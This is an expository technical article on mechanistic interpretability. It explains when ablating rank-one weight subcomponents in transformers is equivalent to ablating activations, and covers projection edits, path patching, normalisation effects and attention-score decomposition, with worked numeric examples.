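# Ablating parameter components versus ablating activations in mechanistic interpretability

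## What it means to ablate a weight or an activation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal mechanisms of a neural network produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the field exists because people design the training procedure, which determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Much of the field's evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher removes or replaces part of the network, runs the network again and checks how the output changes. Removing a part's contribution in this way, fully or partly, is called an *ablation*.

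Researchers can ablate a network's weights or its activations. *Weights*, or parameters, are numbers the network learns during training that then stay fixed, so they are the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes on a particular input. In a basic step of the network, a matrix of weights multiplies a vector of activations, and the product, usually after some nonlinear function, becomes the next vector of activations. The prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" pass through the same weights but produce different activations. Ablating an activation means running the network to some point, overwriting a number or vector there, and continuing the run from the altered value. Ablating a weight means changing the matrix itself and then running any input through the edited network.

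### Writers, readers and the graph

Most work on this subject concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of the stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back through another linear map. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

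The layers alternate between attention layers, whose *heads* move information from one token position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately through many *neurons*. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and each adds its own term to the stream. A component that adds to the stream is a *writer*, and one that takes its input from the stream is a *reader*; heads and MLPs are both. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each reading, so a reader's input depends on the overall size of the stream as well as on the part the reader picks out.

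Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a component adds to it stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. For example, a component in layer 30 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues count a hundred times more neurons in the layers so far than dimensions in the stream. Different pieces of information then have to overlap in the same dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*.

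This lets us picture the network as a graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the *nodes* are typically attention heads and MLPs, and an *edge* runs from one node to a later node that reads its output. A *circuit* is a part of this graph that accounts for some behaviour, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

Ablating a node changes the input to every later component that reads from it. To ablate an edge, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace one input of one later component and leave the node's output to the others unchanged. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models. The circuits looked up to 85 percentage points more accurate when the researchers kept every edge leaving a circuit's nodes than when they kept only the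 edges that the search had selected.

### Replacing an activation

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run, the receiver, with its value from another run, the donor. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with factual recall. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation, such as an MLP's output, with its saved value. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, that MLP's output carried information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for each MLP shows which ones carry that information.

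A patch reveals only components whose activations differ between donor and receiver, so the choice of donor determines what the experiment can detect. If the donor is an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure locates where the model represents the language of the text. It may miss the recall of the fact entirely, since both prompts call for the same fact.

Ablations of activations need no carefully matched donor:

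- *Zero ablation* overwrites the activation with zeros.
- *Mean ablation* overwrites it with its average over some set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* overwrites it with its value on another input, drawn at random.

In each case the new value carries no information about the current input, though the choice of value can change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching, whereas Li and Janson reserve it for a random draw. The narrower sense is more useful, because taking the new activation from a random input tests something different from taking it from a deliberately matched one.

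### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers use these interventions to support claims that part of a model is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A *necessity test* disables the part in a run that otherwise works and checks whether the behaviour breaks. A *sufficiency test* supplies the part's working value in a run where the behaviour is absent and checks whether the behaviour returns. For a whole circuit, the usual sufficiency test is to keep the circuit intact, ablate everything else and check whether the model still performs.

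The necessity test, which spoils a component, and the sufficiency test, which restores one in a spoiled run, can give different results, as a small example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose components A and B both feed C, and only C affects the output. If C works only when A *and* B are both right, spoiling either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. Restoring A alone in a spoiled run does nothing, because B is still wrong. If C instead works when A *or* B is right, restoring either one repairs the behaviour, so each is sufficient, but spoiling A alone does no harm because B is still right. An experimenter who ran only the necessity test on this second network would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

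A component can also be sufficient to restore a behavior without being the whole mechanism. Another of their examples is an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and makes "Prize" more likely. Restoring that neuron's output in a corrupted run is enough to bring "Prize" back. But the restored value came from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so it includes the head's contribution as well as the neuron's.

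Bayat Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail strict versions of the two tests. Even passing them supports a fairly modest conclusion. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, an ablation that suppresses a behaviour shows that this intervention changes the behaviour on the prompts tried. It does not show that the mechanism is located in that one place, or that the result will hold for other prompts.

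### Choosing the parts

The parts discussed so far (neurons, heads and layers) are the ones the architecture supplies. They are easy to find and switch off, but there is little reason to expect each of them to do one job. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and one computation can also spread over several heads or layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate but still a bad explanation, because it is needlessly long and its units mix functions together. Deleting a polysemantic neuron can damage several computations at once while leaving most of each intact, so the change in output is hard to attribute to any one of them.

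One response has been to look for better units among the activations. Sparse dictionary learning describes each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, and transcoders fit simple functions that imitate what a layer does to its input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) credit this work with real advances in understanding networks' intermediate representations. But they object that the fitted functions have a different form from the network's own, so a researcher who understands a transcoder still doesn't know which weights to change.

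The alternative is to divide up the weights. Listing all of a network's weights in order gives one long vector. A *parameter component* is another vector of the same length, and a set of parameter components sums to the original weights. Many useless sets meet that condition, so the methods also try to minimize the number of components needed on any given input and the complexity of each component. Braun and colleagues use the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they would form one vector in weight space. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs that call for the fact, while deleting the vector should make no difference on other inputs.

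Working with vectors as long as the whole network is expensive, so the later methods split each weight matrix separately into *subcomponents*:

W = Σ_c U_c V_c^T

Each term is a rank-one matrix with an input direction V_c and an output direction U_c. The subcomponent takes the dot product of an activation vector with V_c, which gives a single number called the *inner activation*, and outputs U_c scaled by that number. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. Subcomponents that work together, in the same matrix or in different ones, can then be summed into a full parameter component.

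Ablating a subcomponent means multiplying its term in the sum by a *mask*. A mask of 1 keeps the term, 0 deletes it, and a value in between removes part of it. The methods train a predictor of each subcomponent's *causal importance* on a given input. This is a value between 0 and 1, and the higher it is, the less of the subcomponent can be ablated on that input without changing the model's output.

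Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and ended up with 9,972 subcomponents in use. On average, about 205 of them (2%) had a causal importance above zero at any one token position. Keeping only those and deleting the rest raised the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training compute. The model can therefore produce similar text with few subcomponents, but its predictions get worse. This result does not settle whether a network of this kind has true mechanisms for a decomposition to find, and Bushnaq and colleagues grant that one must first accept their existence on philosophical grounds.

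Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, learned components that were each as large as the whole network and used gradients to estimate which ones the network needed for a given input. It was tested only on toy models. In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the rank-one pieces, which reduced the compute needed, and replaced the gradient estimates with random partial ablations. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the April 2026 method that produced the figures above, adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. In July 2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduced a variant that decomposes only the parts of a network that process chosen inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey used it to extract the part of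 a four-block transformer that handles CSS, the styling language of web pages, with about 7% of the compute of the published full decomposition, and then applied it to a 12-block model.

### One computation or every computation

A researcher who suspects that some part of a network carries a behaviour can test this by deleting the relevant piece of a weight matrix, or by leaving the weights alone and overwriting an activation. In practice, researchers treat both as evidence for the same informal claim, that the component is responsible for the behaviour. But *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) stresses that the two methods act on different objects. Overwriting an activation changes one computation on one input, while editing a weight changes the map the network applies to every input. There is no accepted rule for when the two methods should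 agree.

The question matters in practice because circuit discovery relies mostly on activation patching, while applications tend to require changing the weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey, for example, edited the weights of their 12-block transformer to permanently remove a memorised passage. If patching and weight editing can give different results for the same component, a circuit found by patching may be a poor guide to what an edit will do.

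Ablating weights and ablating activations can also overlap. Adversarial parameter decomposition gives every subcomponent its own mask at each token position of each input. Ablating a subcomponent this way changes a weight matrix, but the change applies to only one position in one run, just like an activation patch. When, then, is removing part of the weights equivalent to replacing an activation?

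## Why zeroing a rank-one weight component is the same as zeroing one activation

For a single rank-one subcomponent on a single input, the two operations are always equivalent, and the proof takes a line of algebra. Suppose a weight matrix W multiplies the activation vector a. Since W is the sum of its subcomponents, the output is

W a = Σ_c U_c (V_c^T a) = Σ_c U_c h_c

So each subcomponent adds its write direction U_c, scaled by its inner activation h_c. Now put a mask m on one subcomponent c and leave the others at 1. Its contribution goes from U_c h_c to m U_c h_c, which changes the output by

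−(1 − m) U_c h_c

Multiplying the number h_c by m, without changing the weights, has exactly the same effect as multiplying the subcomponent by m. Deleting the subcomponent (m = 0) is therefore zero ablation of h_c.

An ordinary run of the network never computes h_c as a separate number, because it multiplies a by W in one step. But we can redraw the graph to split this multiplication into two steps. The read step takes the dot product of a with every V_c to get the inner activations. The write step multiplies each U_c by its inner activation and adds up the results. The redrawn network computes the same function, and h_c is now a node that an experimenter can overwrite. The training algorithm in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* already contains both the activation view and the weight view. Bushnaq and colleagues compute the inner activations, h = V a, to predict causal importance. They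 also build the masked matrix U Diag(m) V, where Diag(m) has the masks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying that matrix by a gives U Diag(m) h, which is the write step applied to inner activations rescaled by the masks.

The size of h_c means little by itself, because doubling V_c and halving U_c doubles h_c without changing the subcomponent. This doesn't affect ablation, since zero stays zero and a mask is only a ratio, but it makes h_c hard to compare across subcomponents. In their work on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore multiply h_c by the length of U_c. By the identity above, the absolute value of this product is exactly how far the layer's output moves when the subcomponent is deleted. This distance can be large even where causal importance is low, because later layers may suppress the effect.

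In practice the learned subcomponents don't sum exactly to W, and adversarial parameter decomposition keeps the difference as an extra remainder matrix. The identity still holds because the remainder, like any bias in the layer, contributes the same amount whether or not h_c is scaled. The remainder can have a high rank, so zeroing one number may not be enough to ablate it.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that activation patching requires the experimenter to choose a baseline value, and that intervening on parameters doesn't. This is correct, but the identity implies that deleting a subcomponent gives the same network output as choosing zero as the baseline for h_c.

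### Deleting a component and projecting out its direction

For example, a 2 × 2 matrix might have two subcomponents. The first reads along V_1 = (1, 0) and writes along U_1 = (1, 0). The second reads along V_2 = (0, 1) and writes along U_2 = (1, 1). On the input a = (2, 1), the inner activations are h_1 = 2 and h_2 = 1, so the subcomponents contribute (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the output is (3, 1). Deleting subcomponent 1 changes the output to (1, 1), while masking it by 0.5 instead changes the output to (2, 1).

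Researchers often project out a direction instead. Projecting U_1 out of the output sets the first coordinate to zero and gives (0, 1), whereas deleting subcomponent 1 gives (1, 1). The results differ because subcomponent 2 also writes partly along U_1, and the projection removes that part too. More generally, Khemais states that deleting terms and projecting the output agree for all coefficients only if the surviving write directions are orthogonal to the deleted ones.

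That condition fails badly when a network packs many features into few dimensions. One toy model in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* represents five input features in two hidden dimensions, and the method recovered five subcomponents that match the matrix's five columns almost perfectly. In such models the columns can form a regular pentagon. If they do, deleting one subcomponent leaves the other four unchanged, but projecting out its write direction flattens the plane onto a line. Two of the remaining features keep 95% of their length and the other two keep 59%, with only one dimension left to distinguish all four.

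An experimenter can also project V_1 out of the input a before the matrix acts. In the two-component example this gives (1, 1), the same as deletion, but only because V_1 and V_2 are orthogonal. When a matrix has more subcomponents than columns, its read directions can't all be orthogonal.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used a two-sided version to edit GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model. They rescaled U_c and V_c to unit length, giving û and v̂, and changed the matrix to

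W − (û^T W v̂) û v̂^T

The number in brackets measures how strongly the whole matrix maps v̂ onto û. Other subcomponents affect this number only if they overlap with both the read direction and the write direction. The table shows the result of each edit on the example above and on a variant where subcomponent 2 has read direction (1, 1), so that the two subcomponents overlap in both their read and write directions.

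| Edit | Output if V_2 = (0, 1) | Output if V_2 = (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (3, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Delete subcomponent 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Project V_1 out of the input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Project U_1 out of the output | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Christensen and Smith's edit | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |

In the second case, all four edits give different results. Each still subtracts a rank-one matrix from W, so each is equivalent to zeroing one inner activation, but a different one for each edit. In the first case, for example, projecting U_1 out of the output removes a piece that writes (1, 0) but reads (1, 1), with an inner activation of 3 rather than 2. So a researcher who ablated "the direction U_1" and another who ablated "subcomponent 1" may have run different experiments, regardless of whether they edited weights or activations.

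Deletion is the natural choice if the decomposition is right, since it leaves the other subcomponents unchanged, but the two-sided edit is safer when the decomposition might be wrong. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers only a few inputs, spare subcomponents can take on computation that the original model doesn't perform. Subtracting such a subcomponent would add something to the weights that wasn't in the original model, whereas the two-sided formula removes only as much as W contains along that pair of directions.

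### The same result for heads and MLPs

The argument doesn't depend on learned subcomponents. Suppose an attention head has computed an activation z, which its output matrix W then writes to the residual stream as W z. Khemais considers projecting a unit direction u out of that matrix, which replaces W with W(I − u u^T). The head's output then changes by exactly

−(W u)(u^T z)

Projecting a direction u out of the input to W has the same effect as deleting the subcomponent of W with read direction u and write direction W u, by the masking identity. Projecting out several orthogonal directions has the same effect as deleting one such subcomponent per direction.

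From here Khemais proves an equivalence for the network as a whole. An experimenter can ablate part of a single component in two ways:

- Edit the component's output matrix and run the network from scratch.
- Leave all weights alone, replace the component's output with its projected value, and recompute everything downstream.

Both ablations give the same value at every node. The network computes z before W acts, so editing W can't change z. Applying the projection to the matrix or to the activation gives the same product, so every later computation receives the same inputs and applies the same weights. This holds however the experimenter chose the projection, and whether it acts before or after the output matrix, as long as both ablations use the same one.

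Khemais calls this patch-edit equivalence. The replacement value is the component's own activation with a part removed, so patching in a value from another prompt is a different experiment. The theorem also covers only one component at a time. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) shows that when an experimenter removes components in several layers, predicting the result from their contributions in the intact network is generally not exact.

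Khemais also checked the equivalence numerically on five small transformers. The networks had learned to look up the value paired with a key, and a marker indicated whether the displayed symbol was the key itself or a stand-in for it. In each network, he ablated one component on 400 fresh inputs, once by zeroing the weight component and once by zeroing the activation, and compared the gap between the logits (raw output scores) of two candidate answers. That gap was typically 3.9 to 8.5 logits. The results of the two methods differed by a median of at most 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ logits, and never by more than 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is rounding error. A second task with a smaller network gave the same result.

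The algebra guaranteed agreement this close, so the test mainly shows that the code is correct. It is not evidence that the removed directions were the right ones. Khemais estimated them from differences in activations between matched inputs, and any error in the estimate affects both methods equally, so it doesn't show up when they are compared.

In his control experiment, he estimated the directions for the activation ablation from different data, and the median difference rose to as much as 0.69 logits, with a maximum of 6.6. On the second task the median was 2.44. So if one team ablates weights, another ablates activations, and each estimates the direction from its own data, they could easily get different results for the same component. It would be natural, but wrong, to conclude from this that weights and activations behave differently.

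### Fixed edits and per-position masks

The masking identity applies to one matrix multiplication, at one token position in one input. Permanently deleting a subcomponent is therefore equivalent to zeroing h_c at every position of every input.

Parameter decomposition can mask a weight matrix differently at each token position. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 24 decomposed matrices and takes up to 512 tokens as input, so a pass over a full-length text can involve 12,288 different masked matrices. By the identity, such a pass is equivalent to running the original network with many interventions on inner activations, each at a specific token, and no network with fixed weights computes it.

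The masks can even depend on information that the language model doesn't have. This method's predictor of causal importance attends to the whole text in both directions, so whether a subcomponent counts as ablatable at one token can depend on later tokens, which the language model can't access at that position. There are good reasons to let the predictor use context, though. Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A predictor that considers each token in isolation may have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows "manager".

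Ablating a subcomponent at one position is a much narrower intervention than deleting it from the weights. In a case study by Bushnaq and colleagues, the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after the prompt "< u , v". The circuit they extracted for this prediction includes five subcomponents of the second layer's attention output matrix at the position of "v". Ablating those five there cuts the probability to 0.015, and is the same as zeroing five activations at one token. Deleting them from the weights would remove them at every position in every prompt, and one of them appears to be active on markup and code of any kind.

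If a subcomponent's causal importance is zero at every position in a text, training has pushed the output to stay the same under any mask between 0 and 1. Permanently deleting the subcomponent should therefore do little harm on that text, to the extent that training succeeded. If its importance is high at even one position, permanent deletion applies a mask there that was never used in training, and the only way to learn the effect is to run the edited model.

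Christensen and Smith did this with GPT-2-small, which they decomposed on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found three subcomponents in the first MLP that were active only on an athlete's name, two for Bryant and one for Woods. They removed the corresponding directions from the original weights with the two-sided edit. The probability of the correct sport fell for the targeted athlete and hardly changed for the other. For Bryant, the largest drop required removing one direction for the first name and another for the surname. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when prompted for golf's most famous athlete. Here the per-position importances were a good guide to a fixed edit. But a subcomponent that responds to one person's name is probably an easy case, because it should have little effect on most other text.

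The effects of an edit are harder to predict when it changes a subcomponent instead of deleting it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that makes the model more likely to predict the letter "o", to make it turn every emoticon into a surprised face. This edit changes the output by the difference between the new and old write vectors, times h_c. It therefore has an effect wherever h_c is not zero, even where the subcomponent is causally unimportant.

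To measure the side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues compared their manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. With only 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but it did not disturb text in general any less. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task. Their decomposition offered little guidance on side effects of this kind, because its training only tests whether shrinking an unimportant subcomponent is safe, not what happens when the subcomponent writes somewhere new.

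### Components of higher rank, or in several matrices

Some mechanisms need more than one read direction. A component of rank r in a single matrix is a sum of r subcomponents, and ablating it multiplies all r inner activations by the same mask. The equivalent node is then a vector of r numbers rather than a single number.

Zeroing the whole vector is well defined, but zeroing one of its entries may not be. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the two-dimensional hidden layer of a toy model, and the method split it into two subcomponents. Any pair of perpendicular directions would have worked equally well. Deleting both removes the whole matrix whichever pair the method finds, but deleting one removes an arbitrarily chosen direction. In another toy model, the method split an output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were all important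 together. Individually they looked noisy, as expected if they form a single rank-50 component with no preferred set of directions.

Using one shared mask is also a weaker test than using several. If the outputs of two subcomponents cancel, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one does, so they count as causally important only if they are masked separately. Bushnaq and colleagues mask the rank-one subcomponents separately and group them into components only afterwards, which they acknowledge makes their training stricter than it needs to be. They don't know whether this causes problems in practice.

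A component can also have subcomponents in several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a toy network to compute 100 simple functions with neurons spread over two MLP layers. The decomposition found one subcomponent per function in each layer's input matrix, so removing the full component for one function means zeroing two inner activations at different depths. Complete deletion sets the second inner activation to zero whatever its value would have been, but a partial mask multiplies its value in the altered run, which the first ablation may already have changed. If a signal passes through both subcomponents in turn, with only linear steps in between, a mask of one half on each leaves a quarter of the signal.

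The pieces of a component may even act at different tokens. Attention compares a query computed at one token with a key computed at another, and a single mechanism can include weights for both. The clustering method that Bushnaq and colleagues use to assemble components only groups subcomponents that are important at the same position, so it can miss such pairs. Ablating one of these components for a single prediction would require masking the query piece at one token and the key piece at the other.

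## Which connections a weight ablation cuts in a transformer

Deleting a subcomponent zeroes one inner activation. The effect on later computations depends on which matrix the subcomponent belongs to. Every weight matrix in a transformer layer either reads from the residual stream or writes to it. In each layer of the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the attention query, key and value matrices and the MLP input matrix read from the stream, while the attention and MLP output matrices write to it. The model therefore has 16 matrices that read and 8 that write. An embedding matrix starts the stream, and an unembedding matrix turns its final value into logits.

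### Writers, readers and single edges

Leave normalisation aside for a moment. Suppose writer i adds the vector w_i = W_i z_i to the stream, where z_i is its activation just before the output matrix W_i. Reader r multiplies the stream by its input matrix R_r. Pick a unit direction u in the stream. Because the stream is a sum, the part of r's input that came from i along u is

R_r u (u^T w_i)

Each pair of a writer and a later reader has one such term, so the terms fit in a grid with a row for each writer and a column for each reader.

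Removing u from a writer's output matrix replaces W_i with (I − u u^T) W_i. This sets u^T w_i to zero, which removes that writer's term from every later reader and clears a row of the grid. Removing u from a reader's input matrix replaces R_r with R_r (I − u u^T). This sets R_r u to zero, which removes the terms from all earlier writers to that reader and clears a column.

In the four-layer model, with each attention layer counted as one writer, removing a direction from the first attention layer's output matrix cuts 14 edges. One goes to the MLP in the same layer, 12 go to the input matrices of the three later layers, and one goes to the unembedding. Removing a direction from the last MLP's input matrix cuts eight edges, one each from the embedding, the four attention layers and the three earlier MLPs. Because this model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, an edit to that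 matrix clears a row and a column together.

Suppose component A adds 2 along the direction u and component B adds 1, while components C and D both read along u and neither receives the other's output.

| Intervention | C's input along u | D's input along u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Remove u from A's output matrix | 1 | 1 |
| Remove u from C's input matrix | 0 | 3 |
| Cut only the edge from A to C | 1 | 3 |

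In general, neither kind of weight edit can produce the last row. A adds a single vector to the stream, and C and D both receive that vector. C receives only the total, so its input is 3 whether A added 2 and B added 1 or A added 1 and B added 2. Cutting the edge from A should leave 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

The exception is a direction that only A writes or only C reads, since its row or column then has only one term. Real models may come close to this. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that language models write features into low-rank subspaces of the stream, which act as communication channels to the later layers that read them. They could predict known interactions between heads in different layers from the weight matrices alone. But large weights do not prove that an edge matters. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection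 of interpretability research, components that never interact on real data can still have large *virtual weights* between them, meaning a large product R_r W_i.

An experimenter who works on activations can isolate the edge by giving C its own altered copy of the stream. This is *path patching*. *Observable Propagation* (2023) gives the formula for a single edge: C's input x becomes

x − o_clean + o_dirty

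where o_clean is A's output in the normal run and o_dirty is its output in the donor run. Every other reader still receives x. If o_dirty is A's normal output with u projected out, the result is the last row of the table.

The original version of path patching, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), tests the connection between a sender head and a receiver, such as the query input of a later head. The experimenter replaces the sender's output, holds the other attention heads at their original values and records the resulting value at the receiver. A final run on the original prompt inserts the recorded value at the receiver and recomputes everything after it. Holding the other heads fixed blocks any influence that passes through a third head. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish a direct connection from one that runs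 through an intermediate component.

Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later end year. They changed the last two digits of the start year to "01" and passed the altered input along chosen paths only, for example from the eleventh attention layer through the eleventh MLP to the logits. Deleting the attention layer's output weights would also have affected the other components that use its output.

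Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. A network with two layers f_0 and f_1 and a residual stream computes f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x. They label each appearance of the input separately:

f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0

Changing x_3 alone tests the edge from f_0 to f_1. Deleting f_0's output weights would remove both the x_3 and x_1 terms, and deleting f_1's input weights would remove both the x_3 and x_2 terms.

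They tried this on *induction heads*, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. The simplest hypothesis is that these heads' value and query inputs depend only on the token's embedding, which reaches them directly through the residual stream. On a scale where 0% is no better than cutting off the induction heads and 100% matches the original loss on every token, this hypothesis scored 64% for values and 49% for queries. Adding the routes by which first-layer heads pass on information about the same token raised the scores to 86% and 73%, so the induction heads seem to use both the direct and indirect routes. Deleting a direction from their value matrix would have cut both at once, so the experimenters couldn't have told the two hypotheses apart.

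### Removing a direction from the whole stream

Clearing the whole grid is easier than clearing one cell. Suppose an experimenter multiplies the embedding, every output matrix and every output bias by (I − u u^T). If e is the embedding vector and w_1 to w_n are what the components would add without this last projection, the stream after n components is

(I − u u^T)(e + w_1 + … + w_n)

which has no part along u at any depth. The same result follows from leaving the weights alone and projecting u out of the stream after the embedding and again after every write. Both runs start from the same projected embedding, so the first component receives the same input in each, computes the same activation and adds the same projected output. The argument then repeats for the next component. This set of weight edits is therefore equivalent to an activation ablation at every depth and every token. Projecting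 u out at one depth only is a weaker intervention, because later writers can add it back.

The experimenter could instead remove u from every reader, including the unembedding. The stream still contains u, but no matrix reads it. Without normalisation, this gives the same output as editing all the writers.

### The effect of normalisation

With normalisation, the two edits give different outputs. Root-mean-square normalisation divides the stream by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates before each reader receives it. For a stream x = (3, 4), the divisor is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.536, so the reader receives (0.849, 1.131).

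If an experimenter deletes the first coordinate in the reader's weights, the second still contributes 1.131. Deleting it from the stream before normalization leaves (0, 4), so the divisor falls to 2.828. The second coordinate, which the ablation was not meant to affect, then contributes 1.414, or 25% more.

The factor is the stream's length before the deletion divided by its length after, here 5/4. One direction usually makes up little of a wide stream's length, and removing 1% of the squared length enlarges the rest by only 0.5%. Removing half of the squared length enlarges the rest by 41%, so the effect matters most when an ablation removes many components at once.

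Editing a writer's weights therefore clears its row and also rescales what all later readers receive from every other writer. Editing a reader's weights doesn't rescale that reader's input, because the normalisation has already happened. To make the two edits match, experimenters can reuse the divisor from the original run, which in the example again gives 4 / 3.536 = 1.131.

### Queries and keys

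An attention head takes the dot product of the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token it can attend to. Each dot product is a *score*. A softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors.

Splitting the query and key matrices into subcomponents also splits the score. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the score between a query at token i and a key at token j is

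s_ij = Σ_{c,d} h^Q_c(i) (U^Q_c · U^K_d) h^K_d(j)

Here c runs over query subcomponents and d over key subcomponents. Each pair contributes to the score the product of its two inner activations and a fixed number that measures how well their write directions align. Deleting a subcomponent deletes every pair that includes it. In the second attention layer of the four-layer model, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, which makes 720 possible pairs. Deleting one query subcomponent removes 48 pairs, and deleting one key subcomponent removes 15. To remove a single pair, an experimenter has to subtract its term from the score during a run, which is an intervention on activations.

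The effect of a deletion on the head's output depends on the softmax. Suppose the scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, which gives attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If deleting a query subcomponent changes the scores to 0 and 0, both weights become 0.5. If the two tokens' values along some direction are 1 and 3, the head's output along it rises from 1.24 to 2. But deleting a query-key pair that adds the same amount to every score changes neither the weights nor the output.

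Christensen and Smith note that an attention layer with no important query or key subcomponents is still in use, because it attends equally to all available tokens. They therefore chose not to compare the size of their decomposition with that of pruned networks.

### Attention pieces that span several heads

An attention head may not be the right unit of analysis, because one subcomponent can write to every head's queries. This is possible because the query matrix of an attention layer stacks the query matrices of all its heads. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how the weight of each query and key subcomponent in the second layer was distributed across heads, and found none confined to a single head. They treat this as only weak evidence that the layer's computations span heads, because a nonzero weight may not do anything important.

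The analysis of attention to the previous token is stronger evidence. One head in this layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also attend to it. The largest query subcomponent is causally important on 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key subcomponent on 99.8%. The model rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the alignment between two subcomponents depends on the distance between the tokens. In several heads, this pair aligns most strongly at short distances.

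Bushnaq and colleagues then ablated the largest query subcomponent, which sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on average attention. Subtracting only this pair's term from the attention scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

The second test is needed because the same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines. That pair directs attention to such tokens further back. Deleting the query subcomponent removes both behaviours. The deletion shows that attention to recent tokens depends on this subcomponent, and the subtraction from the scores shows that it comes from one pair.

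A query subcomponent can also be strongly active but have no effect if no matching key is present. One such subcomponent in the same layer has a large inner activation on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually causally important only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". Two key subcomponents respond to those words, and when neither is active, the query-key product in the attention score is small. This mechanism is concentrated in two heads and is rather crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

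### Values and outputs

Value and output ablations leave the head's own attention weights alone and change what it moves. If A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, the head adds

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

to the stream at token i, where x_j is the normalised stream at token j, W_V is the value matrix and W_O the output matrix. The value matrix acts at the source token, before the averaging, and the output matrix acts at the destination, after it.

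Ablating a value subcomponent at one source token therefore removes its contribution to every later token that attends there. Ablating an output subcomponent at one destination removes what it passes on from all sources. In the example with attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and values of 1 and 3, the original total is 1.24. Ablating the value at the first token leaves 0.36, and ablating it at the second leaves 0.88. Ablating the output subcomponent that passes on this direction at one destination leaves nothing there, but other destinations still receive both values. A permanent edit to either matrix applies at all positions, so the distinction between source and destination disappears.

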